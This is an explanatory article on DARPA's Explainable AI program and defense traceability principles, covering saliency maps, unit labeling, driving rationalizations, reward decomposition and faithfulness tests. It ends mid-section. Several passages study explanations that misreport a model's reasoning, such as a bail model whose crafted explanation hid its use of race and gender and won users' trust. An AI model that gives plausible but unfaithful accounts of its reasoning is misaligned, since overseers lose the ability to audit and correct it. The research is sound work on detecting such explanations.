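# The DARPA Explainable AI Program and Defense Principles for Traceable AI

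## The program's aims and what a faithful explanation is

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early and speculative technology for the US Department of Defense. From May 2017 to 2021, DARPA paid twelve teams to make machine-learning systems explain their outputs to the people who rely on them, and to work out how to tell good explanations from bad ones. In 2020, the Department of Defense adopted a principle that its AI be "traceable", which roughly means that the relevant people can understand and audit how developers built a system and how operators use it. NATO adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability" in 2021.

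People can find an explanation clear, satisfying and useful even when it misreports what the system did. The program and the two principles should therefore be assessed on whether they involve checking explanations against the system itself or only against users' reactions.

### Why learned models need explaining

Early AI systems mostly reasoned with rules. A programmer working with an expert, such as a physician, wrote rules like "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this infection", and the software chained them together until it reached a conclusion. It explained the conclusion by printing the chain. DARPA recalled in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the program, that these traces had supported much early research on explanation.

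The traces were limited because, as Gunning and Aha pointed out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), a summary of a system's inner workings often did not give users what they needed to understand it. But a trace was clearly faithful, since the steps it printed were the ones that had produced the answer.

Rule-based systems lost out because they cost too much to build and failed in situations their developers had not foreseen. Machine learning does not require written rules. The developer of an image classifier collects thousands of labeled pictures and runs a training procedure that adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the software's output matches the labels. To classify a new picture, a neural network multiplies the pixel values by the first set of weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats these steps layer after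 layer. Anyone can print out a complete and accurate record of this arithmetic, but nobody can read it, because individual weights do not stand for "wing" or "wheel" the way a line in a rule base did.

Explaining a learned model therefore takes extra work. Developers can either restrict the model so that people can read it directly or produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model that wasn't built to be readable. One common form of post-hoc explanation is the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most to the output. Post-hoc explanations simplify the model, and the simplification can be wrong in ways that a rule trace could not.

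### The 2016 call for proposals

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that DARPA formulated the program in 2015. The agency spent a year surveying researchers and comparing possible lines of work, and it published its call on August 10, 2016. Bidders had until November 1 to send full proposals, for a planned start the following May. David Gunning, who created the program and managed it until 2019, briefed them the day after the call appeared. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), listed the questions that existing systems left users with, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?"

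The program aimed to produce a set of techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. End users here are people who rely on a system's output but are not machine-learning experts. Appropriate trust includes distrusting the system when it is wrong, which makes it a harder goal than winning people's trust. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself*, a news report on the call, presented the problem as one of winning trust, since people would not make full use of AI until they trusted it not to fail.

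DARPA had two such users in mind. One is an intelligence analyst whose software sifts large collections of images, video and other data and recommends items for a closer look. The analyst must weed out the software's many false alarms, then decide which items deserve more effort and which to report as evidence. The software's accuracy can also drift over time without warning. The other user operates an autonomous system such as a drone. DARPA's example was a test operator who tries out a newly developed machine and must judge how to use it on future missions, including missions and conditions its designers never planned for. An explanation that misstates why the machine acted could be especially harmful to this operator, who wants it to predict behavior that nobody has yet observed.

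The agency also began by assuming what it called an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. In its view, deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, often performed best and was hardest to explain, while decision trees, which classify by a series of simple questions, were easy to explain but less accurate. A chart in the call showed this tradeoff across families of techniques, and DARPA hoped to fund methods that would improve on that tradeoff.

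In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) criticized the chart for having no data behind it and no units on its axes. (Gunning's slides did label the explainability axis "notional".) She argued that on structured data with meaningful variables, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved performance significantly. Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data. She granted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, and DARPA's analyst worked largely with images and video, so the assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability was more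 defensible for the program's own problems than in general. But she held that even for images, designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

### Eleven builders, a psychology team and an evaluator

DARPA outlined three strategies and let bidders combine them or propose others. The first was to train interpretable models, which a person can read directly, such as short lists of rules. The second, deep explanation, was to alter a deep neural network so that it learned more explainable features or generated explanations along with its outputs. The third, model induction, was to treat a finished model as a black box, vary its inputs, watch its outputs and infer a simpler model that approximates it.

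In one sentence of the call, under model induction, DARPA also invited methods that use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This fits poorly with the rest of the call. In ordinary speech, a rationalization is a reason that someone supplies afterwards, and DARPA did not require there that the reason match what had happened inside the model.

DARPA chose eleven teams to build what it called explainable learners. Each had to deliver a model and an explanation interface, the display or dialog through which the user receives the explanation. Gunning had told bidders to expect between $800,000 and $2 million a year per team. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update by Gunning (2017), lists the lead institutions. Berkeley, UCLA and the contractor Charles River Analytics worked on both problem areas, data analytics and autonomy.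 Carnegie Mellon, Oregon State and the research company PARC worked on autonomy alone. SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Rutgers, Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Dallas worked on data analytics.

The twelfth team, led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was to summarize what psychologists know about explanation, build from it a computational model to predict how well an explanation would work, and advise everyone else. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

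DARPA planned two phases. For the first 18 months, each team would demonstrate its technology on a test problem it chose. Over the next 30 months, the evaluator would set common problems for all the teams and run ordinary machine-learning systems on the same problems for comparison. The teams would hand over software toolkits at the end. DARPA later gave up the common problems.

Gunning and Aha held that researchers must assess an explanation by how it helps human users, which requires experiments with people. The measures DARPA first proposed also focused on the user, covering satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance, trust, and ability to spot and correct errors. DARPA's call also mentioned fully automated checks that developers could run as often as they liked, but it did not specify what those checks would compare. Teams were free to test their explanations against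 their models, but none of the listed measures called for such a test.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Gunning's 2017 update gives an example of what success would look like. The current system outputs "This is a cat" with a probability of 0.93, and the future system adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. The explanation is sensible, but it doesn't show whether those features influenced the classifier's result.

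The terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" come from research on natural language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. They think the useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or range of inputs.

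Suppose DARPA's analyst uses a neural network that labels satellite photographs as containing an aircraft or not. In the training pictures, nearly every aircraft stood on a runway, and pictures without aircraft seldom showed one. Training favored whatever produced correct labels, so the network learned to respond to the long pale strip of the runway. Each time the network reports an aircraft, the system displays an explanation that highlights the wings in color and attributes the label to their swept shape in a line of text. The developers had trained a separate component to produce these explanations, using aircraft descriptions in which human experts wrote about wings.

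The analyst will like this explanation because she would look for wings herself, they are plainly visible in the picture, and the label is usually right. Then she gets a photograph of aircraft dispersed across a grass field, with their wings in full view. The network finds no runway and reports no aircraft. Because she believes that the system relies on wings, she takes this as good evidence that the field is empty and moves on. On another day, the network reports an aircraft in a hazy picture of a bare runway, and the explanation cites wings that she cannot quite make out. She may well accept the report anyway. A faithful explanation would have marked the tarmac. She would have found that odd, and it would have warned her about the pictures on which the network fails.

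Researchers have found real classifiers that behave like this one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the task of telling land birds from water birds as its running example. Models trained on this task often rely on the background instead of the bird. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognized many horses by a source tag, a small credit in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting the tag out sharply weakened the evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from car to horse.

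Explanations helped in that case, because a kind of saliency map had drawn attention to the corner of the picture, and the editing confirmed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that a neural network recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplane pictures. But people had looked through the maps for all 20 categories of object and missed this. The researchers noticed it only when they used software to group the maps by similarity.

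One safeguard is to measure how often the explanation and the model agree, which researchers call fidelity. If L is the share of inputs on which a simple explanatory rule and the model give different outputs, fidelity is 1 − L. In the aircraft case, let r be 1 when a picture shows a runway and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 when it shows swept wings and 0 otherwise. The network's output is r, but the explanation gives it as w. If r equals w in every test picture, L is 0 and fidelity is perfect, even though the explanation names the wrong cause. The error shows up only in pictures where r and w differ, such as the one with the grass field. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) used a construction of this kind in *How do I fool you?* to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still be misleading.

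The researchers also tested whether a misleading explanation could make people trust a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender and ignored the defendant's earlier jail terms and missed court dates, then asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model itself, 9.1% said yes. Others saw an explanation designed to mislead them, which left out race and gender and cited jail terms and missed court dates. That explanation agreed with the model on 98.2% of the test cases, and 88% of the students who saw it said yes. The percentages are rough because each of the four groups had only about ten students. The experiment shows how much a false explanation can raise trust among people with relevant training, but it provides little evidence of how often developers produce one by accident.

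Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read, which supply their own explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious, writing that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. Researchers had applied this label to attention weights, the numbers inside some language models that indicate how much the model draws on each word, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reveal what drives the output.

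### What users' reactions can reveal

The remaining terms describe the user. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), the measurement guide from the program's psychology team, defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The team measures it by asking users in a questionnaire whether, for instance, the explanation seems complete and detailed enough. A mental model is the user's own idea of how the system works and when it will fail. Appropriate trust means relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The team expects a sensible user to trust the same system for some tasks while mistrusting it for others. Overreliance, which the guide calls "unwarranted reliance", is accepting a wrong output.

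Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that good, satisfying explanations lead to a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. The aircraft analyst's case shows one way this can fail. She is highly satisfied, but her mental model is false. She trusts the network most when the wings are clearest, whether or not there is a runway, and every aircraft she misses by following its advice is a case of overreliance.

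There is experimental evidence that people's satisfaction with an explanation does not always match their understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practiced choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. A third received no explanations, a third received informative ones, and a third received "placebic" ones, which sound like explanations but add no new information. In a later test without help, the informative group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group, yet the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. Compared with the group that received no explanations, the informative group earned significantly more bonus money, but the difference in the size of their errors fell just short of significance. The placebic explanations were not false, so the study does not test faithfulness directly, but it suggests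 that a satisfaction score would be a poor way to detect a false explanation.

Performance at the task is a better measure of usefulness, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it cannot establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would still misrepresent what the model had used. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

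Of the measures that involve users, a test of the user's mental model comes closest to catching the false explanation in the aircraft case. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking users to predict what the system will do in both typical and unusual cases. Shown a picture of aircraft on a grass field, the analyst would predict a detection, but the network would report nothing. The test's designer would have to include such a picture, though, and would do so only by luck unless they already suspected that the network relied on runways.

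## How the program's explanation techniques work

The false explanations in the aircraft example came from a component that had learned to write about wings from human descriptions. The XAI program's teams built some explainers of that kind, but most of their techniques drew more directly on the model. Some ran the model many times and recorded its outputs. Others read numbers from inside it, or used a model whose arithmetic people could follow.

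### Saliency maps

One way to test whether a runway affects a classifier's output is to cover it up and run the classifier again. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned this idea into an algorithm called Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. They worked at Boston University, which was part of the Berkeley team, and acknowledged partial funding from the XAI program.

RISE needs only an image and a classifier that it can run repeatedly. It draws a coarse grid, seven cells by seven in the experiments, and switches each cell on or off at random with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid until it is slightly larger than the image, smooths the edges between cells, and crops the result at a random position so that the cell boundaries do not always fall in the same places. This produces a mask of numbers between 0 and 1. Multiplying the image by the mask leaves some regions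 visible and darkens the rest. RISE runs the classifier on the masked image, records its score for the class of interest, and repeats the process with new masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50.

A pixel's importance is the classifier's average score over the masks that leave that pixel visible. Let I be the image, f the classifier's score for the class, M₁ to M_N the masks, and E[M] the average value of a mask, which is one half here. The importance of pixel p is approximately

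S(p) ≈ 1/(N · E[M]) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p)

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The saliency map is therefore an average of the masks in which masks with high scores count for more.

Suppose the aircraft photograph has two regions, the runway and the wings, and RISE applies each of the four possible masks once. The network's score is 0.9 when the runway is visible and 0.1 when it is not. With N = 4 and E[M] = 1/2, the divisor is 2. The runway gets (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9, and the wings get (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The wings get 0.5 even though they have no effect on the score, because half of the masks that show the wings also show the runway. The useful information in a RISE map is therefore the contrast between regions, which the map displays on a color scale with red for the highest values.

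The coarse grid avoids two problems with masking each pixel independently. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would have 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks, and scattered dark pixels can change a classifier's score erratically. However, the grid's large cells make it harder to isolate a small or thin cause. The method also needs thousands of classifier runs for every explanation, and Petsiuk and colleagues report that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size.

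In the RISE paper's opening example, ResNet50 reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The researchers suspected that the training data contained few black sheep. RISE can reveal such an error because its calculation doesn't use human judgments about where the network should look. But it does not show which property of a region matters. If a map highlights a runway, the user can't tell whether the network responds to its length, color or texture. Another limitation is that RISE measures the network's response to partly darkened pictures, which are unlike the ones it was trained on.

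Since RISE uses only a system's inputs and outputs, it works on a system whose internals are secret. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for software that locates objects in images, still includes RISE.

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, produces a similar display from the network's internal gradients and activations. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) published *Grad-CAM* before the program began. Co-authors Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra later received an XAI grant that helped pay for an extended version. Gunning and Aha list the method as part of the system built by Raytheon BBN, whose team included Georgia Tech, where Parikh and Batra worked.

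The method applies to convolutional networks, which pass many small pattern detectors over an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each location. The detectors in the last convolutional layer respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and their feature maps are coarse (14 by 14 in VGG16).

Grad-CAM first calculates how much the score for a class would change if each number in a feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and developers' software already computes gradients during training. Averaging the gradient over all locations gives the weight of feature map k:

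αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for the class, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at location (i, j), and Z is the number of locations. The heat at each location is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative results set to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

For instance, the weights for the "aircraft" score might be 0.8 for a map that responds to runways and −0.2 for one that responds to grass. A location with a runway value of 2 and no grass gets a heat of 1.6. A location with a grass value of 3 and no runway gets −0.6, which becomes 0. Setting negative values to zero limits the display to evidence for the class, since negative locations probably belong to something else in the picture.

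The user sees a blurred patch of color over the image. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the patch by a finer pixel-level map, which can show the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat from other cats. When they used the maps to help train software that outlines objects, the software failed on thin bicycles, which they attributed to the coarse grid's low resolution.

Grad-CAM needs one run of the network and part of a backward calculation, so it takes far less computation than RISE. It also uses the network's actual activations and gradients. However, a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so if a score has leveled off, a feature can have a gradient near zero even though removing it entirely would change the output. Grad-CAM also loses detail by averaging gradients over locations, because a pattern that counts for the class in one corner of the image and against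 it in another gets a single weight.

### Labels for internal units

RISE and Grad-CAM mark a region of the image, but the user has to guess what the network found there. Network dissection instead names the network's pattern detectors, or "units". *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique with funding from outside the XAI program. The acknowledgements of a longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), list the program as a funder.

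The method depends on a large set of pictures in which people have already labeled the contents, mostly pixel by pixel. The labels cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. For each unit, the software runs the network on all the pictures and finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of each picture and marks the region above that level. Then it compares the marked region with the region that people labeled as, say, "lamp". The score for unit k and concept c is the overlap divided by the combined area, summed over the pictures x:

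IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Mₖ(x) is the region the unit marks, L_c(x) is the region with the human label, and IoU stands for "intersection over union". Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept when the score exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score. This cutoff is lenient, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each need to overlap by only 77 pixels to pass. The researchers found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable.

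The researchers also asked people whether the automatic labels fit. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognize places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The method can only find concepts that are in its picture collection, which had few suitable names for the simple patterns that first-layer units mostly respond to.

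Bau and colleagues tested whether, with so many concepts to choose from, some label would fit any combination of units. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of them. This need not change the network's outputs, because a matching change in the next layer can undo the mixing exactly. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The labels therefore reflect something particular about the units that training produced.

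Labeling a unit does not show whether it contributes to a given output. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) recounts an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. This matters for systems like Raytheon BBN's, which turned the activity of labeled units into sentences. In Gunning and Aha's example, the system identifies a bicycle and cites its wheels and handlebars. The units behind that sentence were active, but activity alone does not establish that they determined the answer.

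Charles River Analytics used experiments to explain AI models. Its software probed a model for concepts that people had defined, systematically included or removed them, and built a causal model of how they affected the output. It then presented the result to the user as a narrative. The team first applied this technique to pedestrian detection and the Atari game Amidar.

Researchers have since applied unit labeling more widely. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats any single number computed from the input as a unit. That includes the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that separate a layer's activity into components that are easier to name.

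### Written explanations for self-driving cars

A passenger may find a sentence more convenient than a heat map, but a sentence is also easier to make up. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of text. An "introspective" explanation draws on the internal state of the system that controls the car, while a "rationalization" justifies the car's behavior afterwards. The acknowledgements list the XAI program and Berkeley DeepDrive, an industry-linked research group.

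One driving system has two parts, a controller and a text generator. The controller takes the four latest frames from a dashboard camera, along with measurements such as speed, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. It divides the view into a grid of 240 regions and gives each one an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each region's features by that region's weight before using them, so a region with zero weight cannot affect the output. The text generator describes what the car is doing and gives a reason, for example, that the car slows down because the light is red.

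The researchers built three versions of the generator. In the "strongly aligned" version, it receives the visual information after the controller's attention weights have filtered it. In the "weakly aligned" version, it has attention weights of its own, but training penalizes it when they differ from the controller's. The penalty is

λ × Σₜ Σᵢ αᶜ(t, i) · [log αᶜ(t, i) − log αʲ(t, i)]

where αᶜ(t, i) is the controller's weight on region i at time t, αʲ(t, i) is the generator's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero when the two sets of weights match. It grows most when the generator neglects a region to which the controller gives a lot of weight. The third version, the rationalizer, has its own weights and no penalty. All three receive the controller's acceleration and change of course, so even the rationalizer has information about what the car did.

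In one clip, the controller attended to a slow vehicle ahead. The aligned generators gave that vehicle as the reason for the car's behavior, but the rationalizer omitted it and wrote that the car was turning right.

Alignment ties the text to the right part of the picture, but the generator learns its wording from explanations written by people. The researchers trained it on 5,588 videos of human driving. They had asked online workers to imagine themselves as driving instructors and write down what each driver did and why. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, these reasons are rationalizations, and they concern human drivers instead of the controller. A generator can therefore use the same parts of the image as the controller and still give the reason a human observer would expect. Petsiuk and colleagues call models trained on human explanations "third-person" and argue that such models do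 not produce high-fidelity explanations.

The main tests either compared the generated explanations with human ones or asked people whether the generated ones were correct. Judges accepted 66.0% of the weakly aligned explanations, 64.0% of the rationalizations and 62.4% of the strongly aligned explanations. With 250 clips, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so people who read only the text had little basis for telling whether an explanation was grounded in the controller.

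Attention weights also leave some doubt about which regions caused an output. Only regions within the controller's attention can affect the output, but some of them may have no effect. An earlier study tested the attended regions and removed those without an effect, a step Kim and colleagues left for future work.

### Explaining decisions over time

A drone or a game-playing program makes a long series of choices, and it may make one of them because of a consequence many steps later, which a map of its current view would not show. Oregon State's team worked on agents that learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Many such agents estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward they can expect if they take that action now and then follow their policy (their usual rule for choosing actions). They take the action with the highest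 Q-value.

One total hides the trade-offs behind it, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. Before training, the designer divides the reward into named components, and the agent learns a Q-value for each one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the two equations, in which s is the situation, a is the action and c runs over the components:

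R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a supply drone can fly directly over contested ground or take a detour, and its designer has defined four components. The agent has learned these values:

| Component | Direct route | Detour | Detour minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies on time | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Fuel | −10 | −25 | −15 |
| Damage | −35 | −8 | +27 |
| Detection | −5 | −2 | +3 |
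| **Total** | **10** | **20** | **+10** |

The drone takes the detour because its total is higher, at 20 compared with 10. An ordinary agent could report only those totals. The last column is a "reward difference explanation", which shows what the agent expects to gain and lose by choosing one action over another. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a shorter "minimal sufficient explanation", which keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 20 and the reduction in damage alone is worth 27, so the short explanation is that the drone took the detour to avoid damage.

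In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues show how Oregon State presented these numbers. In a simple strategy game, an agent controlled a tank and chose which of four quadrants to attack. For each possible action, the user saw a set of bars, one for each type of reward the agent predicted.

The bars have an unusually direct connection to the decision, because the agent adds up those same numbers when it chooses. But they do not show what in the scene led the agent to predict 35 points of damage, and the prediction may be wrong. The designer must also choose the components before training, so nobody can add the explanation to a finished agent that learned only a total. Splitting the reward need not make learning harder, and researchers first proposed the architecture to make learning more efficient, since each component usually depends on only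 some features of the situation. Engineers continue to apply it in new fields, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) includes it among methods for wireless networks.

For a later game, Oregon State built an agent that plans ahead. One learned component predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later for each pair of moves by the two players. Another ranks the possible moves so that the agent can discard weak ones, and a third estimates how good the final positions are. The agent uses these components to build a tree of possible futures, then selects its move from that tree. Dodge and colleagues argue that the full tree is a "sound and complete" explanation because it records everything that went into the choice. But the tree is far too large to read, so the interface shows a small part of it, which may leave out the branch that decided the move, and lets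 the user move around the tree.

Some agents carry information from one moment to the next in a memory, a list of numbers that changes with every observation. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) turns such an agent into a state machine, a diagram with a limited number of states and arrows between them. The method inserts components into the trained network that convert the memory and each observation into codes with a limited number of values, with the aim of keeping the agent's behavior the same. Researchers then run the agent and record which action it takes and which memory code comes next for each pair of memory and observation codes. They can draw this record as a diagram. For a delivery robot, the diagram might have states for traveling, waiting and unloading, though researchers have to work out those meanings by watching what the robot does in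 each state.

The first diagrams were often large, so researchers reduced them with a standard procedure that merges states with equivalent behavior. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that this can hide what the agent is doing, because it merges states with different meanings. The robot might wait in the same way for a door to open and for a person to pass, and the smaller diagram would show both as a single state. Danesh and colleagues instead started from the full diagram and applied reductions that preserved the policy's key decision points. They tried this on seven Atari games and three control problems.

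### Explaining by example

Rutgers's team explained a model by showing a few of the cases from which it had learned. Bayesian teaching chooses these cases by simulating a learner. Let h be the conclusion that the user should understand, such as the model's classification of an image, and let D be a small set of training examples. The probability of choosing D is

P_T(D | h) = P_L(h | D) · P(D) / Σ_D′ P_L(h | D′) · P(D′)

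P_L(h | D) is the probability that the simulated learner reaches conclusion h after seeing the examples in D. P(D) is any prior preference among sets, such as a preference for smaller ones, and the sum in the denominator is over all the candidate sets. Suppose there are three candidate sets with equal priors, and the learner would reach the model's conclusion with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. These add up to 1.8, so the method chooses the sets with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

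In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek, who took over the program from Gunning in 2019, presents a medical use that Rutgers developed with GE Healthcare. The model examines chest images for pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that is common in battlefield injuries. The method selects example images with and without the condition and shows them beside the patient's image so that the radiologist can compare them.

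*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) presents Bayesian Teaching as a way to mathematically model the person receiving the explanation. People tend to assume that an AI system classifies things as they would, and well-chosen examples might correct that assumption.

The formula favors examples that help a learner predict the model's output correctly, but it does not by itself require the learner to rely on the same features as the model. For example, a set of aircraft photographs could teach the analyst to predict "aircraft" correctly even if she looks at wings while the network relies on runways. The selected examples reflect what the model treats as similar if the developers build the simulated learner to compare images using the model's own internal features. If the learner uses other features, the examples may reflect only what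 the developers think is similar.

### Models that people can read

Some teams tried to make the model itself readable. The University of Texas at Dallas worked on tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees and several kinds of diagrams and circuits for calculating probabilities. "Tractable" means that software can compute these probabilities exactly and reasonably fast, while many other probabilistic models require approximation.

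For example, suppose such a model identifies whether a cook in a video is cutting or stirring. Before it takes any objects into account, it assigns a probability of 0.3 to cutting and 0.7 to stirring. A knife is visible in 90% of cutting scenes and 10% of stirring scenes. When a knife appears, the model multiplies along each branch, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for cutting and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for stirring. It then divides 0.27 by the total, 0.34, to get a probability of 0.79 for cutting. The explanation is that the knife raised the probability of cutting from 0.30 to 0.79, and each step of that explanation is a step the model took. The user can question the 90% figure and change it.

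The Dallas team demonstrated its system on cooking videos with text descriptions. According to Gunning and Aha, users could explore the model, correct it and add background knowledge. But another component first has to recognize objects, such as a knife, in the video's pixels. The team combined its models with neural networks, so a readable calculation could depend on a recognition step that nobody could read. If the network had learned to report a knife whenever it detected a chopping board, the explanation would describe the calculation correctly but mislead users about the scene.

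Texas A&M took a related approach called mimic learning, in which a deep network made the predictions and a simpler model provided the explanation for the user. This kept the network's accuracy, but the explanation is post hoc, and the simpler model can differ from the network it describes.

### Whether explanation methods can raise accuracy

DARPA began the program assuming that accuracy and explainability conflict. By the end, the program's managers thought that explanation could sometimes improve accuracy. One reason they gave was that training a system to produce explanations gives it another signal to learn from.

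Their clearest numerical results come from *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018), a method that uses explanations without showing them to anyone. It addresses "fine-grained" classification, in which the classes look very similar, such as variants of one aircraft. A network usually outputs the class with the highest score. Guided Zoom takes several of the highest-scoring classes, uses a saliency method to find the part of the image that supports each one, and checks how reasonable that evidence is. If the network's first choice is one bird species but the supporting region does not resemble the evidence for that species in the training images, the method can switch to another candidate.

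Turek credits the technique to Berkeley's work on the program and reports results for the 101-layer network ResNet-101. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The method removed about 15% of the errors on birds and 11% on the other two datasets. These gains are useful and suggest that the saliency maps carried information about the image. However, Turek compares the method with the plain network, which does not separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of a second, closer view of part of the image. The gains also do not show whether a person would understand the network better after seeing the maps.

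Explanations can also help people improve a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on similar pictures but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and a check of the training pictures found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the total number of pictures the same, accuracy on the balanced set rose to 90%. The maps helped the researchers see what to change, though a count of errors by gender might have led them to the same fix if they had thought to make one.

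In other cases, accuracy and explainability were independent or in conflict. When Bau and colleagues replaced units with random mixtures of those units, the network lost most of its readable units but none of its discriminative power. Kim and colleagues found a modest conflict in their self-driving system. Making the controller attend to fewer regions made its attention maps easier to read and generally brought the written explanations closer to human ones. However, at the setting with the best explanation scores, the average error in predicted acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 meters per second squared. At a stronger setting, it reached 5.02.

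## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers can test an explanation by changing the input or the model and checking whether the result fits the explanation, without asking anyone whether it is convincing. If a saliency map marks the runway as the reason for an "aircraft" label, blacking out the runway should lower the network's score for that label, and blacking out the wings should not. Researchers inside and outside the XAI program developed several such tests in 2018 and 2019, although DARPA's call did not require them.

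### Deleting and inserting pixels

Many researchers had graded saliency maps by comparing them with boxes that people drew around objects. In one such test, the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier may rely on something other than the object. If a classifier recognizes cars by the road under them, a map that marks the road is correct but scores a miss. In the aircraft example, a map would score a miss for marking the runway and a hit for marking the wings.

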